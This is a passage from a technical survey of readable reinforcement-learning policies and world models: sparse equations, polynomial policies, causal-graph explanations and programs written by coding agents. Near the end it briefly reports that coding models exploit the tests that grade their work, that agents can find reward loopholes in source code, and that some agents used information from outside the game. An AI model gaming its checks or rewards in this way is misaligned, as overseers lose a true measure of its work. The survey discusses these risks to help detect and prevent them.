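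$$\dot{x}_{k+1} = 0.998\,\dot{x}_k + 0.063\,u_k + 0.032\cos^2(\theta_k)\,u_k + 0.030\sin^2(\theta_k)\,u_k$$

$$\dot{\theta}_{k+1} = \dot{\theta}_k + 0.148\sin\theta_k - 0.142\cos(\theta_k)\,u_k + 0.005\,x_k u_k - 0.007\,x_k^2 u_k + 0.004\,x_k\cos(\theta_k)\,u_k$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ the pole's angle from upright, $u$ the push on the cart, and a dot marks a velocity.

In the first equation, a push has about the same effect whatever the pole's angle. The squares of a sine and cosine always add up to 1, so the last three terms come to about $0.094\,u_k$. In the second equation, the sine term is gravity tipping the pole over. The last three terms make the pole's motion depend on the cart's position, which makes no physical sense on a level rail, so they are probably errors in the fit. They are small, but anyone who knows some mechanics can spot them, which would be much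 harder in a neural world model.

SINDy-RL can also learn a reward as an equation when the agent's observations don't include what the reward measures. The swimmer earns reward for its body's forward speed but observes only the speed of its front segment, $v_x$. The learned reward was

$$\hat{r} = 0.917\,v_x - 0.086\,\theta_1^2 + 0.141\,v_x^2$$

where $\theta_1$ is the body's orientation. It matched the true reward well when the trained swimmer swam. The formula also contains a possible exploit. The squared term is positive in both directions, so when $\theta_1$ is 0, swimming backwards faster than about 6.5 earns a positive reward. The learned model allowed speeds up to 10. A real swimmer may never move that fast, and Zolman and colleagues report no such behaviour, but a designer could find and remove this loophole before training a policy on the formula.

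### A polynomial in place of the policy

SINDy-RL's equations describe the environment, but the policy trained in them is still a neural network. Zolman and colleagues therefore approximate the network with a polynomial. They run the network inside the learned equations, add noise to the states it visits, record its average action in each one, and fit the polynomial to the results. Of the 88 works on readable policies that Saulières lists, only six express the policy as equations.

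On the cart-and-pole task, replacing a network of 4,674 parameters with a cubic polynomial of at most 55 coefficients changed the median score by only about 1 percent. On the three-cylinder flow task, a quadratic polynomial with 66 terms did better in long tests than the network it copied, including in flows more chaotic than those used to train either one.

On the single cylinder, the polynomial reduced drag by only 3.7 percent, compared with the network's 8.7 percent. The network had learned to switch abruptly between turning the cylinder as hard as possible in one direction and in the other, and a smooth curve can't reproduce such abrupt switches.

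A person could calculate the cart's next push from the polynomial's 55 coefficients, but would have trouble saying what any one of them means. The fitting method favours short formulas, but the resulting policies were not sparse. Because the inputs include both the sine and cosine of the angle, different sets of coefficients can also describe the same policy. Engineers can still use standard methods to study where a polynomial controller is stable, but as with decision trees, the results apply only to the copy. In one case, the network had become unstable after too much training but the polynomial copied from it had not, so studying the polynomial would have missed the fault.

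### Answering "why" and "why not"

A causal graph can explain a policy's actions without replacing the policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used one for an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. A person draws the graph. Each arrow links a cause to an effect and is labelled with the action that connects them. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots. Depots and barracks affect how many units the agent can train, and more units destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings, which earns reward. As the agent trains, regression on its stored experience estimates the size of each effect.

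To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. It reports only the action's immediate effect and the last variables before the reward. The answer is that the agent built the depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program uses the learned effects to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, and reports how those conditions differ from the current state. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and the program estimates that barracks would be the better choice with three, so it answers that building a depot is more desirable.

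Both answers assume that the agent acts to get the reward at the end of the chain. In CoinRun, a graph in which moving right leads to the coin would explain each step as a way to reach the coin, even though the trained agent ignores the coin.

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using them to predict each agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 83.8% for a pole-balancing agent and 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle well. They did not report a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common action, so the StarCraft II result is hard to interpret.

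They also ran a study with 120 people in four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group received no explanations, and another was told which variables an action was likely to increase. The other two could ask "why" and "why not" questions and got answers from a causal graph, one group in a simpler version and the other in a more detailed one. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0.

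| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Simpler causal graph | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler graph did significantly better than both relevant variables ($p = 0.034$) and no explanation ($p = 0.006$), while the detailed graph did not. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful from watching. The improvement is moderate but relevant to inspection, because the study measured whether people could predict the agent, not just whether they liked the explanations. The clips came from ordinary play, so the study doesn't show whether the graphs would help people predict the agent's behavior if the game were changed. The explanations didn't significantly affect how much people trusted the agent.

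### Missing terms, contact and too many sensors

SINDy can only find terms that are in its library. The true equations for the cart and pole divide one expression by another, so no sum of the library's terms can reproduce them exactly. SINDy-RL still learned the task, probably in part because it refitted the equations around the states the policy was visiting.

A missing term can do more harm outside the range of the recorded data. Suppose the pendulum's library has powers of the angle but no sine, and the data includes only small swings. The formula $-9.8\,a + 1.63\,a^3$, where $a$ is the angle, matches the true effect of gravity almost exactly at an angle of 0.5. Near the top, at 3.1, the true value is about −0.4 but the formula gives about 18. The formula looks as simple as the correct one, so reading it may not reveal the problem. SINDy-RL can estimate its uncertainty from how much its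 20 models disagree, but they all use the same library, so they may all make the same mistake.

Contact is difficult to model because the equations change abruptly when two things touch. The swimmer's joints, for example, stop when they reach their limits. Zolman and colleagues avoided modeling this by ending simulated episodes when a joint bent beyond 100 degrees. That may be sensible for protecting a robot, but the equations can't predict what happens if a joint hits its stop. This solution would not work for walking or grasping, which involve contact all the time.

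Libraries also grow quickly with the number of variables. The wing had 318 sensor readings, and a quadratic library for them would contain 51,040 terms. Zolman and colleagues compressed the readings into two numbers, each a weighted sum of all 318. This keeps the equations short, but a reader has to work out what the two numbers mean before learning much about the air from them.

### World models that control well but predict badly

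Equations for a pendulum need its angle and velocity, which aren't given explicitly in an image. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that turns a few frames into a code, together with a model of how quickly the code changes, using recorded images and actions but no reward.

They argue that existing world models can control well without capturing the true dynamics. To measure this, they run a model through a recorded series of actions and compare the codes it predicts with the codes of the frames that actually followed. A score of 100 percent is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The table shows this score one second ahead, averaged over three simple tasks, and the reward on each task out of 1,000. TD-MPC2 learns to predict codes, rewards and values, and uses these predictions to plan. LeWM learns to predict only its codes.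 The last row is the better of two versions of world2vec.

| Model | Prediction score (%) | Pendulum | Two-jointed arm | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 97.7 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 had the highest reward on the pendulum despite its poor predictions. World2vec predicted far better but couldn't swing the pole up from images. It has about 300,000 parameters, compared with TD-MPC2's 5 million.

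The comparison somewhat favours world2vec because it trained on episodes of random actions like those in the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own play. The low scores still matter to an inspector, as they did for the Pong models that lost the ball when an outsider played.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how TD-MPC2 can perform well despite inaccurate predictions. They removed the parts that predict reward and value and suggest actions, then planned using only the frozen dynamics model. Reward fell sharply for agents trained on images, on both the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, while agents with accurate dynamics models did as well as before. The removed parts had therefore been compensating for an inaccurate model, and inspecting only the dynamics model would have missed much of what made the agent successful.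 In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction scores were uncorrelated.

Good predictions don't guarantee good control either. LeWM scored 95.2 percent for prediction after training on world2vec's recordings of the arm, but its reward was only 21. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that its planner considered movements that were rare in the recordings, where the model was less reliable. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) trained a network to answer questions about small grid worlds, such as which squares an agent could reach in a given time. The network scored 0.99 out of 1 on that question, but its average return as a policy was 0.31, against 0.89 for a network trained only to control the agent. This gap is not very surprising, since the first network never trained on reward.

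World2vec's controllers use a neural network for the dynamics, so they don't provide readable equations. Schmidt and colleagues fitted sparse equations only in a separate experiment on 71 chaotic systems without actions. The observations were 50 scrambled numbers instead of images, and the researchers assumed they knew the highest power in each system's equations. For many systems, the fitted equations predicted about as well as a neural network. To compare the fitted equations with the true ones for one system, the researchers had to convert the learned code back into the original variables using the true states, which an inspector with only images would not have.

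## Policies and world models written as programs

The sparse equations of the last section can only add up terms from a fixed library. A program can also contain conditions, loops and memory, so it can describe a door that opens only with the right key. Verma and colleagues had to search a small, specially designed language for the program that drove their racing car, but language models can now write such programs in Python.

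Researchers use this ability in two ways. A model can read an environment's source code and write a policy for it, or it can write a world model from experience and let a planner choose the actions.

### Writing a policy from the source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave Codex, a coding agent running the language model GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulated environments. They call this code a readable world model because it contains the rules for how actions change the environment and earn reward. For each task:

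1. Codex reads the source code, a task description and the format of the observations.
2. It writes a Python program that maps observations to actions.
3. It tests the program, studies the scores and recorded episodes, and revises the code, using up to 1,600 episodes.
4. The researchers freeze the version with the best score over 100 episodes.

Codex was not allowed to train a neural network. The finished program runs without the language model and receives the same observations as the agents it competes with.

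The researchers tested the programs on 16 tasks: StarCraft battles, coordination games, grid puzzles, and simulated landers and walkers. The programs beat the model-free baseline in 15 of them. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85 percent of the time and the baseline won 95 percent. The model-based baselines did better than the programs in four tasks, including both walking tasks, where DreamerV3 came out ahead.

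The table shows how many steps in the environment each method needed to reach a set score.

| Task | Model-free | Model-based | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, unlock a door) | Never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Lunar lander without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

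These counts exclude both what GPT-6 Astra had learned before it saw the task and the cost of running it, which averaged between $0.91 and $26.17 per task depending on the group. Some targets were also low, such as a return of −99 on the walker's obstacle course, which is roughly what PPO reached after 10 million steps.

Codex also wrote policies from recorded data, without running the environment. These had the best average scores in two kinds of maze and a simulated kitchen. They averaged less than the best baseline in MuJoCo locomotion (59.9 against 80.6) and in Adroit, where a robot hand manipulates objects (17.4 against 34.8). Both require precise continuous control.

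### When a Stalker retreats

One of the programs controls three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range, against three Stalkers and six Zealots. It won all its validation battles. When a Stalker has an enemy in view, it retreats if

$$d < 2.8 \quad \text{or} \quad (t < 4 \ \text{and}\ d < 5.7)$$

where $d$ is the distance in map units to the nearest visible enemy Zealot and $t$ is the number of steps since the Stalker's last recorded shot. Otherwise it shoots if a target is in range.

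A reader can predict several things from this rule without running the game:

- If a Zealot stays about 4 units away, the Stalker shoots, retreats for three steps and shoots again.
- An enemy Stalker 2 units away doesn't trigger a retreat unless a Zealot is also close.
- While a Zealot is within 2.8 units, the Stalker never shoots. If it gets stuck in a corner, the program tries to move it sideways instead of letting it fire back.

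The last prediction may be a weakness, and a tester could check it by placing a Zealot next to a cornered Stalker.

Other lines send the Zealots north for their first six steps and east for the next eight, whatever they see on the way. This probably suits the starting positions on this map and would make little sense if someone moved the enemy. A reader can see this route in the code, whereas Atrey and colleagues had to alter the displayed score to investigate whether the Amidar agent was following a memorised route.

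The Zealots then attack the enemy Stalker with the lowest value of

$$2 \times \frac{\text{distance}}{9} + 0.2 \times \text{health} + 0.1 \times \text{shield}$$

where health and shield are fractions between 0 and 1. Together they can change the total by at most 0.3, the same as 1.35 units of distance, so the Zealots mostly attack whichever Stalker is nearest.

The program doesn't explain why the threshold is 2.8. Another line assumes that a Stalker moves 1.4 units per step, so 2.8 is exactly two steps, but nothing in the code connects the two numbers. The threshold could be a deliberate safety margin or simply a value that did well in tests. If a new version of the game made Zealots faster, someone with only the code would have to try different values, because they couldn't calculate a new threshold without knowing the reason for the old one. That would still be much easier than finding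 the equivalent of the threshold in a network's weights.

### Two claims about readable code

Zhang and colleagues also had Codex write policies without the source code, using only the task description, the observation format and the results of its tests. Access to the source improved the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. The table shows some of the results, as win or success percentages for the first three tasks and returns for the others.

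| Task | Model-free baseline | Program, no source | Program, with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkers and Zealots on both sides | 6.3 | 93.0 | 100.0 |
| Eight marines against nine | 94.8 | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| FourRooms (find the goal in a small maze) | 1.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander with wind | 148 | 281 | 278 |
| Two-legged walker | 209 | 236 | 296 |

Programs written without access to the source code also beat the model-free baseline in 15 of the 16 tasks, so most of the advantage over reinforcement learning came from having a capable language model write and test code, not from the readable world model. However, GPT-6 Astra may have seen public copies of these simulators in training. If it did, the comparison understates how much access to the source code helps.

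Access to the source code made a larger difference in the kitchen, where Codex otherwise had only recordings. On the dataset with few complete demonstrations, programs written with the source code finished all four chores in 92 percent of episodes, compared with 3 percent for programs written without it. The recorded reward shows that the robot has completed a chore, but not which one. The source code gives the target position of each object, which let Codex work out which recorded movements belonged to which chore.

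In a second test, on robot manipulation, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write control programs for 28 simulated environments (*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*). GPT-6 Astra did well in most of them without the simulator's source code, because it could run experiments in the simulator. In the ten three-dimensional tasks that depend on contact and friction, its average success rate was 65 percent without the source code and about 86 percent with it. Claude Opus 5 did worse with the source code in at least two of these tasks. Access to the code also let the agents set the simulator to any state and import its helper functions, so the gain may not come only from reading the code.

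A readable world model therefore seems to help most when the physics is hard or data is scarce. Neither comparison tests whether programs are easier to inspect than networks, because the agents wrote programs in both conditions. The evidence that programs are easier to inspect consists of examples like the Stalker rule. A better test would be to have people predict a policy's actions in new situations, as Madumal and colleagues did with causal graphs.

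Such studies of programs are rare. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests this is because participants would have to understand both the task and programming.

Some of the policies that Codex wrote are hardly readable at all. For a simulated walker called Walker2d, one program chose each movement by blending recorded movements from similar situations. It scored 3.7, where the best baseline averaged 81.8. The walker's reward at each step is its forward speed plus 1 for staying up, minus a penalty of at most 0.006 for effort. An episode with return $R$ and length $T$ therefore moves the walker forward by at most

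$$\Delta t\,(R - T + 0.006\,T)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the duration of a step. If an episode lasts 200 steps and returns 190, the bracket is −8.8, so the walker must have ended up behind its starting point. This happened in at least 67 of 100 episodes. The code alone would not have revealed it, because the walker's movements depended on thousands of stored examples as well as the rules for blending them.

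### When the observations change

The programs were fragile, and reading them shows why. A typical line looks up the enemy's distance at a fixed position in a list of numbers. If the list changes, the program reads the wrong numbers or stops working.

Zhang and colleagues tested the programs with different views of the same tasks. They then let Codex revise each program once, using the source code but without running anything. The table gives success or win rates as percentages.

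| Task | Change | Original program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Smaller view | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| FourRooms | Smaller view | 1.0 | 98.7 |
| FourRooms | Whole map visible | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Stalkers and Zealots on both sides | Shorter sight | 5.7 | 34.0 |
| Eight marines against nine | Shorter sight | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Eight marines against nine | Longer sight | 97.7 | 71.3 |

One revision repaired all eight failures in the grid puzzles, where the observation format had changed. It didn't repair the two StarCraft failures, where the format stayed the same but the units could no longer see enemies that their rules depended on. In the last row, the revision damaged a program that had been working.

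Changing the number of units gave similarly mixed results. The marines' program couldn't run in battles of other sizes. After one revision, it won 94 percent of battles with 10 marines against 11, but 14 percent with 5 against 6 and none with 27 against 30. A readable policy is easier to repair than a network, but it still needs testing after the repair.

### WorldCoder writes down what it has learned

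If there is no source code to read, an agent can try to write some. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) introduced an agent that does this with GPT-4, which writes one Python function to predict the next state from the current state and an action, and another to give the reward for a stated goal. A planner then uses these functions to search for a sequence of actions that earns reward.

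The program must correctly reproduce every transition and reward the agent has recorded, and it must imply that the agent can reach some reward from where it starts. When a program fails, GPT-4 debugs it using the failed cases.

The second condition makes the agent explore. Suppose its goal is to open a door with a key, but it has never found the key or earned a reward. It might write a reward function that rewards touching the key. That guess is wrong, but it leads the agent to the key, and the agent uses the experience to correct the program.

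Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how long this can take. If $D$ is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, the agent reaches its goal within

$$D \times (K + 1)$$

actions. Here $K$ measures how varied the possible programs are. It is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one could still contradict a program that explains all the others. Each wrong prediction supplies a new observation of this kind, and the agent needs at most $D$ actions to find the next. With $D = 20$ and $K = 10$, it needs at most 220 actions. The proof assumes that the planner is perfect, that the true rules are among the possible programs, and that the language model always finds a program that meets both conditions.

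In Sokoban, WorldCoder built a working model of the game from its first 50 actions, for about $15. The model also worked on levels with more boxes than it had seen. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data certainly covered Sokoban, but GPT-4 solved only about 15 percent of basic levels when it chose the moves itself. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, which is less likely to have been in the training data. In a simulated household, its model grew to more than 250 lines of code.

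WorldCoder is easier to inspect than the policies written by Codex in one respect, because its reward function is separate code. A reader can see what the agent is currently trying to achieve, including a mistaken guess about the key. The agent takes 5 percent of its actions at random and otherwise follows plans computed from the program, so a reader can work out how editing a line would change its behaviour, at least when the planner is simple.

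WorldCoder assumes a deterministic environment, and someone has to supply each state as a list of objects and their properties. It also failed on levels with five or more boxes, though Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planner rather than the world model.

### Later systems

Several later systems relax these limits. *Code World Model* (2026) describes work by Curtis and colleagues in which a language model helps write probabilistic programs for environments that the agent can't fully observe. *PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs and applies them to Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward takes a long series of correct moves, it learned from a short demonstration that earned no reward. With a planner, it was the only method tested that earned any reward in the game.

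Planning with code can work very well when the code is right. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote the rules of Connect Four as a program, and a standard search using that program beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested planning with a program that matched the true environment exactly against planning with a language model's own predictions. Planning with the program scored 7.5, the same as planning in the environment itself. Planning with the language model's predictions scored 0, worse than the 3.8 from random actions, although some of the model's replies were unreadable and counted as predicting no change.

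In an unfamiliar environment, nobody can check the whole program this way. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested the program against recorded play instead. The agent plays puzzle games with no instructions, writes a Python model of each game, and checks that the model reproduces every recorded screen exactly. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 of 25 games.

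Passing a replay test shows only that a world model fits the recorded data. In CoinRun, a program that gave the reward for reaching the end wall would pass on every ordinary level, because the coin is always next to that wall. An inspector could at least read the reward rule and notice that it doesn't mention the coin.

A follow-up experiment in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether the written model was helping by comparing agents that had to describe each game in words with agents that also had to maintain a program. With GPT-5.5 at the lower of two effort settings, the words-only agent scored 58.9 and the agent with a program scored 51.2. Adding instructions to simplify the program raised the latter score to 58.4, and adding replay checks raised it to 65.6. Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller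 differences may be due to chance. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the words-only agent completed every level.

This is a problem for inspecting agents through their world models. A capable agent may not need to write a world model, and Rodionov's agents were free to act without using the programs they had written. Even an accurate program might not be the reason for an agent's move, whereas WorldCoder's planner has to use its program.

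Programs also struggle to model continuous movement. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) reports that they often predict single steps well while containing the wrong physical law. Adjusting the constants can't add a missing mechanism. The paper proposes having the language model suggest several forms of the law and fitting the constants numerically, but this still fails if none of the suggested forms is right. More accurate predictions also may not lead to better actions. In *PatchWorld* (2026), a hand-designed memory component made predicted observations more accurate but the agent's decisions worse.

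### Long programs, loopholes and missing source files

Long programs can be nearly as hard to follow as networks. The full StarCraft program tracks remembered enemies, search patterns and escape directions, and contains branches for three other battles that never run in the battle discussed here. A reader may understand each line and still struggle to grasp the whole program, as can happen with a decision tree distilled from a network.

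One way to keep programs easy to inspect is to limit their size. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) caps the depth of its scheduling programs at four, though it acknowledges that deeper programs could perform better. Rodionov's simplification instructions are a less strict version of this, and they raised scores in three of four settings. A reader can also run a program on any situation and see which lines it uses. These methods seem adequate for checking a specific concern, such as whether a Stalker ever shoots at close range, but less so for discovering problems nobody has thought of.

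An agent that can read an environment's source code can also find its loopholes. A coding agent with the source of CoastRunners could have written, without trial and error, a program that circles in the lagoon. Coding models already exploit the tests that grade their work, and Rodionov found that agents in earlier versions of his system sometimes used information from outside the game. When Zhang and colleagues measured success by the environment's own reward, an exploit would have counted as a good policy.

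Merler and colleagues kept the source code outside the agents' workspace in their main experiment, cut off network access, and tried to break this isolation themselves. Isolation protects information the agents shouldn't have, but it doesn't fix a faulty reward. A better safeguard is for designers to read the same code first and look for loopholes. If an agent still finds one, the exploit should be easier to spot in a short program than in a network's weights.

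The real world has no source code, but Zhang and colleagues argue that many useful environments are already software and that engineers increasingly build digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real equipment. They acknowledge that a policy may be unreliable where a digital twin differs from reality. Tang and colleagues suggest that object detectors could turn camera images into the lists of objects that WorldCoder needs. Both answers are reasonable for warehouses and computer networks, but less convincing for walking and grasping, where the programs did badly even though Codex had access to the simulator's code.
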